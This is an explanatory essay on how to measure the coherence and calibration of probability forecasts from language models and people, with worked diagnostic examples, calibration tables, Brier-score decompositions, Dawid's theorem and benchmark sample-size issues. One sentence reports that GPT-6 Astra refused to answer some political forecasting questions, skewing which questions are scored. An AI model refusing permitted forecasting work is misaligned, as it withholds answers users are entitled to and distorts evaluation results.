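Support theory and shrinkage both give totals of 1 for two outcomes and more than 1 for three, so totals alone can't separate them, but the wording of the alternative can. With the supports above, "not the bearing" gets 4/(4 + 5), or 0.44, and "the filter or the wire" gets 5/(5 + 4), or 0.56, although they are the same event. A straight-line distortion gives both wordings the same answer because it depends only on the underlying probability.

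### The first test on language models and what followed

Zhu and Griffiths were the first to apply this set of identities to language models. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, and half were about political or social events, such as Greece leaving the European Union by 2025. The models had to reply with a single number for each event and for combinations such as "A and not B".

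The pattern resembled the human one. Expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms averaged close to zero, those with one extra added term were clearly positive, and those with two extra were further from zero. In both model families, the larger model deviated less, but none of the models was coherent.

None of the eight expressions compares an event with its complement, so the design can identify a but not b. The results fit shrinkage, but a constant added to every answer would fit them equally well.

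Repeated answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this, and so does the noise model if it assumes that a person reads only a random sample of memories. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data don't show which model is correct. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-word prediction can be viewed as Bayesian inference. But this argument assumes that the language model truthfully reports its underlying probability, and whether it does is part of what a tester wants to find out.

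Newer models don't all follow this pattern. Imannezhad and colleagues found that the sum of GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average. The sum for the four combinations of two events, such as "A and not B", differed from 1 by 0.001. Under a straight-line distortion, the second sum exceeds the first by 2a, so a could be at most about 0.0006.

Even so, 18.8% of GPT-5's answers to "and" questions exceeded its answer for one of the parts. A straight line with a positive b can't cause that, because it preserves the order of the underlying estimates. The remaining incoherence must come from noise or from something specific to "and" questions. The complement result may also overstate the model's coherence, since GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers and might have used them to calculate the next one.

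The answers from people in the same study don't fit simple shrinkage towards 0.5 either. Their probabilities for the four combinations, which should total 1, missed that total by 1.25 on average. Shrinkage can raise the total to at most 2, a miss of 1, and only if every answer is exactly 0.5.

A straight line also explains little of what Potash measured. The test compares a direct answer for X with the answer implied by the possible causes, and all seven models gave causes probabilities that added up to almost exactly 1. If a model distorts only its direct and conditional answers, the implied answer is

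Σ P(z) × (a + b × P(X given z)) = a + b × P(X),

which is the direct answer. In the breakdown example, shrinkage turns the conditional probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 into 0.71, 0.43 and 0.29. These imply 0.542, and the direct answer also shrinks from 0.56 to 0.542. If the model shrank its answers about three causes as well, their total would exceed 1. Shrinkage shared by all the questions would therefore have shown up in the totals. The persistent residuals need another cause, such as reasoning errors on particular items.

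The direction of the error also varies. In the stock example from Andrews and Sarkar, the probabilities of two outcomes added up to 0.033 less than the probability of "one or the other", whereas people's usually add up to more. That set of answers was unusually incoherent, and arbitrage profit doesn't show the direction of an error, so the study's averages for 15 models don't show how common such a shortfall is.

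### Ten questions about each item

The test of Jev by Li and colleagues can estimate both a and b. Each of its 160 items has three possible labels, only one of which is correct. In 100 items, the labels are for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, they are for whether a medical abstract supports the answer yes, no or maybe to a research question.

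They asked ten questions about each item in separate requests:

- Is the label X? (three questions, one for each label)
- Is the label not X? (three questions)
- Is the label either Y or Z? (three questions)
- Which label applies? (one question)

"Not X" and "either Y or Z" are the same event, so the test also covers support theory's prediction. The study compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, using both Qwen's token probabilities and its stated numbers.

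The underlying estimates are unknown, but their averages are not. Whatever a coherent system believes about an item, its three label probabilities average 1/3 and the three opposites average 2/3. Jev's answers averaged 0.380 for "the label is X" and 0.674 for "the label is not X". Solving

a + b/3 = 0.380 and a + 2b/3 = 0.674

gives a ≈ 0.09 and b ≈ 0.88. The same calculation works for the two readouts of Qwen.

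| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average complement miss, ignoring sign | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average complement total | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average total for three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Estimated a | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Estimated b | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.11 |

Noise explains little of these misses, since Li and colleagues estimated that it would produce misses of only 0.013 for Jev and 0.006 for Qwen's token probabilities. Differences in confidence don't explain the gap between the systems. On pairs where both gave similar probabilities to "the label is X", Jev missed by 0.028 and Qwen's token probabilities by 0.257.

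Jev and Qwen's stated numbers have the same average complement total, but the three-label totals show that the excess comes from different places. Jev's comes mainly from single labels, whose probabilities are 0.047 too high on average. Qwen's comes mainly from statements with "not", whose probabilities are 0.046 too high. Qwen's token probabilities look more like they have been multiplied by a number below 1. The small negative values of a for Qwen may be due to chance. Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions, so at least one of them must distort whatever estimates underlie them.

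The line estimated for Jev predicts an average of 0.674 for both "not X" and "either Y or Z", but the actual average for "either Y or Z" was 0.624. The line also predicts that the sum of the probabilities of Y and Z will exceed the probability of "either Y or Z" by *a*, or 0.09. The actual excess was 0.137, with a 95% interval of 0.125 to 0.150, so one straight line doesn't fit all of Jev's answers.

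Support theory also fails here. It predicts a higher probability for the explicit "either Y or Z" than for "not X", but both systems gave "either Y or Z" a lower probability, Jev by 0.050 and Qwen's token probabilities by 0.063.

Jev's answers can also be read as following one pattern for single labels and disjunctions, with the negated questions as the exception. Fitting the line to single labels and disjunctions gives a ≈ 0.14 and b ≈ 0.73, which is almost pure shrinkage because the two kinds of answer add up to 1.004. This fit is nearly the same in both sets of items. Answers to the negated questions are less consistent, averaging 0.029 above the coherent value of 2/3 for the sentence pairs and 0.029 below it for the medical abstracts. This difference in consistency favours the second reading, but the averages can't prove which question form Jev distorts.

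### Where the straight line breaks down

**Distortions can depend on the question.** Jev treats two descriptions of one event differently, and Qwen's token probabilities depend on the label. They averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", which total 0.53 instead of 1. For labels that themselves express falsity, such as "contradiction", the totals missed 1 by only about 0.11 on average. A single a and b would hide this difference, and using them to correct every answer would make some answers worse.

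Suppose an overconfident system applies a curved distortion, doubling the log-odds of every estimate. It gives the three faults probabilities of 0.50, 0.16 and 0.06, a total of 0.71, while complementary pairs still add up to 1. A straight line with a = −0.29 and b = 1.57 fits these totals, but the distortion isn't linear. The expression with two added and two subtracted terms shows this. A blocked filter and a loose wire can't occur together, so the system answers 0.16 for the filter, 0.06 for the wire, 0 for both and 0.50 for at least one. The expression comes to −0.29, whereas any straight-line distortion of coherent estimates would give zero.

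Jev's individual answers also suggest that the distortion is curved. Under a straight line with a = 0.09 and b = 0.88, every complementary pair should total about 1.05, and noise of the measured size would push well under 1% of pairs more than 0.1 away from 1. The actual share was 19%. The excess over 1 was 0.13 when Jev's answer for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.01 when that answer was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Some of this contrast may be a selection effect, since the grouping uses one of the two answers in the pair. But the straight line also fails on confident answers alone, because it corrects an answer of 0.05 to (0.05 − 0.09)/0.88, a negative probability.

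**Errors in the underlying estimates.** Suppose a system's underlying estimates follow Report A, with 0.7 for the bearing, 0.2 for the filter and 0.1 for the wire, and the system shrinks them to answers of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.22. The three answers total 1.15 and each complementary pair totals 1, as they do for the system whose underlying estimates are the true chances. The tester finds a = 0.15 and b = 0.7 for both systems. Undoing the shrinkage gives 0.7 for the bearing in this system and 0.5 in the other, and only inspections of real machines can show which is right.

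## How are bias and miscalibration measured once outcomes are known?

Once a tester knows the outcomes, the simplest measure of bias is the average stated probability minus the share of events that happened. Suppose a diagnostic system assigns a 0.7 probability of a worn bearing to each of 100 machines and a 0.2 probability to each of another 100. A mechanic opens them all and finds worn bearings in 60 machines from the first group and 20 from the second. The average forecast is 0.45 and the share of machines with worn bearings is 80/200, or 0.40, so the forecasts are 0.05 too high on average.

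The average can be right even when most forecasts are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. A reliability diagram shows them separately by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and plotting each group's average forecast against the share of its events that happened. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. In this example, the 0.2 group lies on the diagonal and the 0.7 group lies 0.1 below it, so all the error is in the high forecasts.

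*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five language models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated of the five.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 36 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 32 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
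| 0.2 to 0.3 | 42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 31 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 36 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 34 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 29 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 24 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The model's average forecast was 0.44 and 40% of the events happened, so its overall bias was only 0.04. But it was overconfident, meaning that its lowest forecasts were too low and its highest were too high.

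Two numbers can summarise the shape of the diagram. The tester fits the line

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast,

where α is the calibration intercept and β the calibration slope. Calibrated forecasts have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 0.5. The bearing forecasts have a slope of 0.80 and an intercept of −0.27. For Claude Opus 4.5 the slope is roughly 0.5, so its log-odds were about twice as spread out as the outcomes justified. Shrinkage has the opposite effect. If a system answers 0.50, 0.36 and 0.29 for faults with true chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its slope is about 1.5.

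### Binned calibration error

Researchers often reduce the diagram to one number, the binned calibration error, also known as the expected calibration error. They divide the scale into bins, usually ten of equal width, and calculate

Σ (n_b/N) × |average forecast in bin b − share of events in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. The bearing forecasts score ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.120.

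The measured calibration error depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose half the forecasts in a bin from 0.3 to 0.4 are 0.31 and 41% of their events happen, while the other half are 0.39 and 29% of theirs happen. The bin's average forecast and event frequency are both 0.35, so its error is zero, although the forecasts in each half are off by 0.10. Narrower bins would reveal this error but would also add noise. With one forecast per bin, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an error of 0.5, because every outcome is 0 or 1.

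With sensible bins, chance still keeps the binned error above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If n events each have probability p, the fraction that occur differs from p by about √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n) on average. Claude Opus 4.5's 300 forecasts had a binned error of 0.120, about twice the roughly 0.058 expected by chance if they were perfectly calibrated.

Individual bins are noisier still. The gap of 0.08 in the row from 0.6 to 0.7 is within one standard deviation of zero. The top row is stronger evidence, since 6 of its 20 events did not happen, while the forecasts implied that only about one would not. If the outcomes were independent, this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

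*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes an alternative, fractional bins, in which a forecast can count towards several bins. For example, a forecast of 0.68 might count 80% towards a bin centred on 0.7 and 20% towards one centred on 0.6. If two ordinary bins meet at 0.7, moving a forecast from 0.699 to 0.701 shifts all its weight from one to the other. Fractional bins avoid this jump because the weights change smoothly, but they do not remove the noise from small samples.

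Isotonic regression forms the groups from the data. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones, and it merges neighbouring groups that break this order. Applied to the table's rows, it shows that events happened 19% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 gave them a probability below 0.2, about a third of the time between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 64% and 70% of the time above 0.6. The model used the whole scale but distinguished only about three levels of likelihood.

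### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score rewards calibration, but it also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. A short derivation separates the two. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the forecasts, all with the same stated probability fₖ, and let a fraction oₖ of its events happen. The average squared error in the group is

oₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)fₖ² = (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The term (fₖ − oₖ)² is the group's miscalibration. The rest would remain even if the forecaster had stated the group's actual frequency. Averaged over the groups, that remainder can be rewritten using the overall frequency o:

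Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = o(1 − o) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)².

The Brier score is therefore

Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

These terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. A lower reliability term is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

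For the 200 bearing forecasts:

- **Reliability:** ½ × (0.7 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.005
- **Resolution:** ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04
- **Uncertainty:** 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The score is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205. If the mechanic treats every 0.7 as 0.6, the score falls to 0.200, the lowest possible without dividing the machines into different groups. This three-term sum is exact only if all forecasts in a group are identical. If a group mixes different forecasts, the sum needs a further term for the variation within the group.

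Foster and Hart show that the score from any proper scoring rule can be split into a calibration part and a remainder, and they connect the calibration part to decisions. Suppose replacing a bearing costs 65 and leaving a worn one in place costs 100 on average. If the stated probability that a bearing is worn is 0.7, the mechanic replaces it, because leaving it has an expected cost of 70. But if only 60% of the bearings in this group are worn, leaving them would cost an average of 60, so miscalibration costs 5 per machine. If a replacement cost 50, the mechanic would replace the bearing at either probability, and miscalibration would cost nothing. Foster and Hart prove that the calibration score equals the avoidable loss exactly when the scoring rule matches the decision.

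The uncertainty term makes raw scores from different question sets hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested models on 287 questions, 62% of which resolved Yes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of about 0.173. On another of their sets, where 22% of 300 questions resolved Yes, a forecaster with no resolution, who gave that base rate every time, would also have scored 0.173.

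### Why calibration doesn't reveal incoherence

A system that always states the base rate when asked one question has a perfect reliability term on that question, but its answers to related questions can still conflict with it. Suppose half of the bearings are worn, and the system answers 0.5 when asked whether a bearing is worn and 0.7 when asked whether it is sound. A tester who asks only whether bearings are worn will find perfect calibration, even though the two answers add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

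Scoring both forms of the question would expose this system's error, because only half of the bearings are sound. But scoring every question doesn't always reveal incoherence. The system that took a machine's age into account for the bearing but not for the wire was calibrated on all three faults, even though each of its reports was incoherent.

### Dawid's theorem

Coherence does not guarantee calibration, but the statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated.

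Dawid's forecaster states a probability each day for an event on the next day, such as rain, and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. Let pᵢ be the stated probability for day i, and let Yᵢ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A tester selects days by any rule that uses only information available before the day's outcome. The rule might select days with a forecast near 0.3, or days that follow rain. Dawid proved that if the number of selected days grows without limit, the average of Yᵢ − pᵢ over them tends to zero with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

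The proof treats the errors as winnings in a fair game. Whatever has happened so far, the forecaster expects Yᵢ − pᵢ to be zero on average, and its variance is at most 1/4. Now divide the error on the nth selected day by n and add up the results. The variance of this sum can never exceed

¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24.

A fair game whose variance stays bounded converges to a limit. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors tends to zero.

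The theorem has the awkward consequence that a coherent forecaster must treat even a lopsided record of its own errors as a coincidence. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that it considers equally likely to be too high or too low, and the actual temperature is higher on 80% of days. The forecaster already knew about its earlier misses when it chose today's figure, so it can't use them again to correct that figure without giving two probabilities to the same event.

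Dawid considered this a problem for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so it seems unreasonable to give lasting miscalibration a probability of zero. He suggested that forecasters treat their own probabilities as doctors treat a statistical diagnosis system, which they modify or discard when its predictions conflict with experience. But revising forecasts this way breaks the rules of coherence, and nothing guarantees that the revised forecasts will be better.

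In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but didn't think it was cause for alarm. He argued that no person could have the distribution the theorem assumes, because they would have to anticipate every future discovery and decide in advance how to respond to it. He also pointed out that a limit places no constraint on any finite record, so the theorem can't be used to tell when a forecaster should start to worry. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid made a related concession, calling a test based on events of probability one "completely unachievable" and saying he hadn't really meant probability one.

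Dawid had left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. Belot (2013) gives a simple version of the argument in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*. If it snows exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, the low forecasts are always followed by snow and the high ones never are. Belot also proves that every forecasting system fails to be calibrated on topologically typical sequences of outcomes, even though a coherent forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated. How much this matters depends on whether being typical in the topological sense has anything to do with being likely. Belot's proof uses an opponent who can repeatedly step in to spoil the forecasts, but in a task such as diagnosing faulty bearings, the outcome doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

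As Foster and Hart recount, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that forecasters who partly randomise their forecasts can guarantee calibration whatever the outcomes are. They need no knowledge of the subject to do this, so good calibration alone is weak evidence of understanding.

### Coherent, learning and still wrong

Dawid's theorem describes what a coherent forecaster expects, but that expectation can be wrong if the forecaster's assumptions are wrong. Suppose a system assumes that bearings are worn in either 70% or 90% of machines, and considers both equally likely at first. The true share is 50%. The system updates by Bayes' theorem after every inspection. If 5 of the first 10 bearings are worn, the odds in favour of 70% are already 69 to 1, and they keep growing. The system's forecast settles at 0.7, which is 0.2 too high. The system is coherent throughout, but more data can't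 correct the forecast because the system gave the true share zero probability at the start.

Some wrong assumptions don't show up in a reliability diagram. In an example from Dawid, a forecaster assumes that rain on one day has no effect on the next day's weather, and forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. Suppose rain follows rain 80% of the time and follows a dry day 20% of the time. Half of all days are rainy, so the forecast approaches 0.5 and the diagram looks perfect. The error appears only if the tester selects the days after rain, when the forecast is still about 0.5 but it rains 80% of the time.

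The same condition applies to language models. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) combines the answers of several language models by Bayesian updating, and shows that the resulting confidence is calibrated if the starting probabilities and the assumptions about the evidence match the process that generates the data. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that the true distribution of human text generally lies outside the set of distributions a language model can represent. Training therefore moves the model towards the closest distribution it can represent, much as the diagnostic system settles on 70%. The probabilities in this argument measure how typical a text is, so even a perfect model of text could give badly calibrated forecasts if people write badly calibrated forecasts.

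### Results for current models

In one of the most recent studies, Wang and colleagues asked eight models to forecast real events in nine areas, including finance, politics, health and sport, as of 1 July 2026, and let them search only pages published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had a binned calibration error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 287 forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins would score about 0.059 by chance, and would rarely exceed 0.09 if the outcomes were independent. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but Claude Opus 5.5's is not.

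The two models were close in accuracy, with Brier scores of about 0.173 and 0.181. An average gap of 0.110 adds at least 0.012 (0.110²) to a Brier score, so most or all of the difference between them could come from calibration. Searching improved the calibration of seven of the eight models, but Qwen3.6-35B's calibration error rose from 0.125 to 0.139 even though its Brier score improved.

Nel's older results range from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but part of the GPT-5.2 figure probably comes from misreading the probabilities it gave. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 0.5 on only one of the 300 questions. If it had answered "yes" on the other 299, it would have been right about 40% of the time, the share of events that happened. It was right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered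 "no" and then stated its confidence in that answer. Read this way, its average confidence was 0.80 and its accuracy was 0.65, so it was still overconfident, but by 0.15 instead of 0.40.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, whose forecasts date from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a newer contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance.

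These scores combine reliability and resolution, so they don't show how well calibrated the systems are. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price, and a system that copies it inherits the market's calibration. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 systems did worse than the price they received, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of systems tested.

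Market prices and other crowd forecasts are a demanding standard. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

**Confidence in answers.** *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state how confident they were in their answers. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better. However, the benchmark measures calibration with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy.

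**Probabilities in words.** *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine language models could describe another system's predictions. Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates for one event, such as a flood or a case of cancer. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

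They use "consistency" and "calibration" in unusual senses. "Consistency" means that a model chooses the same phrase when someone repeats the prompt, so it measures a lack of noise, not coherence. "Calibration" means that stronger phrases go with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases the model never uses. Neither measure requires outcomes. Both run from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 for consistency, 0.96 for calibration on likelihood and 0.37 for calibration on uncertainty. No model exceeded 0.40 on uncertainty, and Gemma3-4B scored 0.07.

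GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases also matched published probability ranges for those phrases, with an average error of 0.08. The low uncertainty scores are harder to interpret, because even the most uncertain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so a model that described nearly all of them as "somewhat certain" was not clearly wrong. Measuring uncertainty by the variance of the estimates raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57. Giving the models the key statistics directly didn't improve their scores, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in turning numbers into words.

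Measured miscalibration can help correct later forecasts only if it persists. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) applied standard corrections, fitted to earlier forecasts, to forecasts on 3,208 Kalshi questions that resolved after August 2025. The corrections made calibration worse. A small language model trained to correct the forecasts did better.

### How many outcomes a test needs

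Suppose a system always says 0.55 and the true frequency is 0.50. To have an 80% chance of detecting this bias at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.05² = 784

independent outcomes. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. A 90% chance requires about 1,050 outcomes. Halving the bias multiplies the number by four, and doubling it to 10 points reduces the number to 196. Near a probability of 0.1 the outcomes vary less, and about 280 are enough to detect a 5-point bias.

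These numbers apply to a single average, so a tester who wants the same precision in each of several bins needs a separate sample for each bin. With 287 events whose probabilities are near 50%, the smallest overall bias that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 8 points. Many published comparisons can therefore find only large biases.

The calculation assumes that the events are independent. If the questions come in groups of ten about the same election or company, and outcomes within each group have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 2,200.

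Correlated outcomes can also make a faultless forecaster look badly calibrated. Suppose a workshop receives 100 bearings from a batch that is equally likely to be good, with 10% of bearings worn, or bad, with 90% worn. Before any inspection, the right forecast for every bearing is 0.5, but the share of worn bearings will be close to either 0.1 or 0.9. Dawid's theorem doesn't cover this case because the forecaster gets no feedback between forecasts. With feedback, the forecaster would recognise the type of batch after a few inspections and adjust.

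Most current benchmarks also collect forecasts without feedback. Wang and colleagues posed all their questions as of a single date, and about half concerned finance or the economy, so one market shock could affect many answers. They reduced this risk by allowing only one main question per family of related events. Nel allowed two questions per series, but all 300 questions resolved within 46 days.

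**Selected questions.** Dawid's theorem allows almost any selection of test days as long as it doesn't depend on the outcome. Benchmarks can break this condition. Suppose 200 events each have a chance of 0.2 and 40 of them happen. If the question writers work from news reports and miss half of the events that didn't happen, the test contains 40 events that happened and 80 that didn't, so a perfect forecast of 0.2 appears 13 percentage points too low.

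Wang and colleagues drew most of their questions from calendars and news published before the forecast date and fixed numerical thresholds by rules set in advance, but the writers of some questions could still see the outcomes. Models can also affect which questions are scored by refusing to answer some, as GPT-6 Astra did with some political questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most ForecastBench questions resolved so far are short-term. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the concern is reasonable because calibration over a week doesn't establish calibration over a year.

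**Leaked answers.** A model may already know an outcome from its training data, or find it on a web page updated after the event. Leaks make a model look more accurate and can hide overconfidence. Suppose that, without leaks, events to which a model gives 0.9 happen 70% of the time. If the model has seen the answers to a third of the questions on which it gives 0.9, and all of those events happened, the measured frequency rises to 80% and the gap falls from 20 points to 10.

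Wang and colleagues had a language model check the date of each web page without seeing the question. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When they checked a sample of 3,087 pages more thoroughly, they found 14 that had passed despite apparently revealing later information. Searching only an archive of pages saved before the forecast date still gave about four fifths of the full improvement in accuracy, so leaks can explain little of the improvement.

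Testing forecasts on events that haven't happened yet removes the risk of leaked outcomes, but it takes time and often leaves a small sample. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that slightly outperformed superforecasters on past questions, with leaked outcomes in an estimated 1.65% of its search results. The system's test on future events covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish its performance from that of the market consensus.

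## How much error comes from incoherence, and does removing it help?

Incoherent forecasts always contain some avoidable error, and a tester can calculate a minimum for it before any outcome is known. The tester can remove this error by replacing the forecasts with the closest coherent set, called their projection. For Report B, which gives the three faults probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25, the projection is 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Projection always improves the total score of the set, but the gain can be small, and individual forecasts can get worse.

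### Why some coherent forecast always does better

Predd and colleagues prove that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every outcome. They also prove that any alternative to a coherent forecast scores worse than it in at least one outcome. Both results hold for the Brier score and for every other continuous scoring rule under which forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

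The table gives the Brier scores, summed over the three answers, for Report B, its projection and the coherent Report A, which assigns the answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Fault present | Report B | Projection of B | Report A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.3875 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Blocked filter | 0.7875 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Loose wire | 0.9875 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| Expected score | 0.6275 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

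The projection beats Report B by 0.0075 in every row. Neither the projection nor Report A beats the other in every row, because both are coherent.

The proof for the Brier score is geometric. Let f be the forecast, g its projection and w the truth assignment for what actually happens, such as (1, 0, 0) for a worn bearing. The Brier score of f is the squared distance from f to w. At g, the angle between the line to f and the line to w is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from g towards w would lead closer to f. That step would stay inside the coherent set, because the set is convex, so g would not have been the closest point. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

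|f − w|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − w|².

Projection therefore improves the score by at least |f − g|², the squared distance to the coherent set. For Report B this is 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075. The improvement is exactly 0.0075 in every case because the coherent reports fill a flat triangle, and the line from B to its projection meets that triangle at a right angle.

The reduction in squared error can also be larger than the squared distance between the original and projected estimates. Only one fault is present, so a worn bearing implies a clear filter. Suppose a system gives 0.95 for the worn bearing and 0.55 for the clear filter, the numbers Predd and colleagues use for a pair like this. Projecting them onto the nearest coherent estimates gives 0.75 for both, a squared distance of 0.08. The squared error also falls by 0.08 if the bearing is worn or the filter is blocked, but it falls by 0.48 if the wire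 is loose.

Report A's expected score is worse than that of the true chances by 0.06, the sum of its squared errors (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Projection can't reduce this excess, because Report A is already coherent and projecting it changes nothing.

Most real forecasts are both incoherent and biased. If a system answers 0.75, 0.25 and 0.15, its expected excess is 0.0675. Projecting the answers gives Report A and removes 0.0075, a ninth of the excess. The remaining 0.06 is bias, which can be detected only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. For a partition with K outcomes and a residual of r, the guaranteed saving is usually r²/K, so small residuals matter little. If the probabilities of three faults sum to 1.05, for example, the guaranteed saving is less than 0.001.

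The guarantee holds only if the logical relations are right. For example, if a machine turns out to have both a worn bearing and a blocked filter, Report B scores 0.6875 and its projection scores 0.78, so projection makes the forecast worse.

Other scoring rules have their own projections. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and shifting every log-odds by the same amount gives the nearest coherent set. For Report B, that set is 0.492, 0.299 and 0.209, and using it lowers the penalty by about 0.017 whichever fault is present.

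### Degrees of incoherence

The squared distance is one of several ways to measure how incoherent a set of answers is. An older approach uses the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book. That loss doubles when the bettor doubles every stake, so Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide it by the size of the bets. They consider three ways to define the size of one bet: its stake, the most the bettor could lose on it, or the most the bookmaker could lose on it. For several bets, they use either the sum of the sizes or the largest size, which gives six measures.

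The choice of divisor has a large effect. Suppose a bookmaker will pay 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if an event happens, and 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the bookmaker both bets collects 1.2 and pays out 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.2. Each stake is 1, so dividing the profit by the sum of the stakes gives 0.1, and dividing by the larger stake gives 0.2. If size instead means the bettor's largest possible loss, which is 0.4 on each bet, dividing by the sum gives 0.25 and dividing by the larger gives 0.5.

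Two measures of incoherence can rank the same answers in opposite orders. For example, a system might give 0.56 to an event and 0.56 to its opposite. The arbitrage profit, which is the guaranteed gain divided by the sum of the stakes, is 0.06 for this pair and 0.05 for Report B. Dividing the guaranteed gain by the largest stake instead gives 0.12 for the pair and 0.15 for Report B.

Like the arbitrage profit, the measure based on the largest stake is a distance. It is the smallest total change that makes the set coherent, which is 0.15 for Report B.

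Schervish and colleagues find that measures based on possible losses can jump. If a system gives a probability of 0.01 to an impossible event, the bookmaker's guaranteed loss equals its largest possible loss, so the ratio of the two is 1, the same as for a probability of 0.5. The stake-based measures give 0.01 and 0.5, which fits the intuition that the second answer is much worse.

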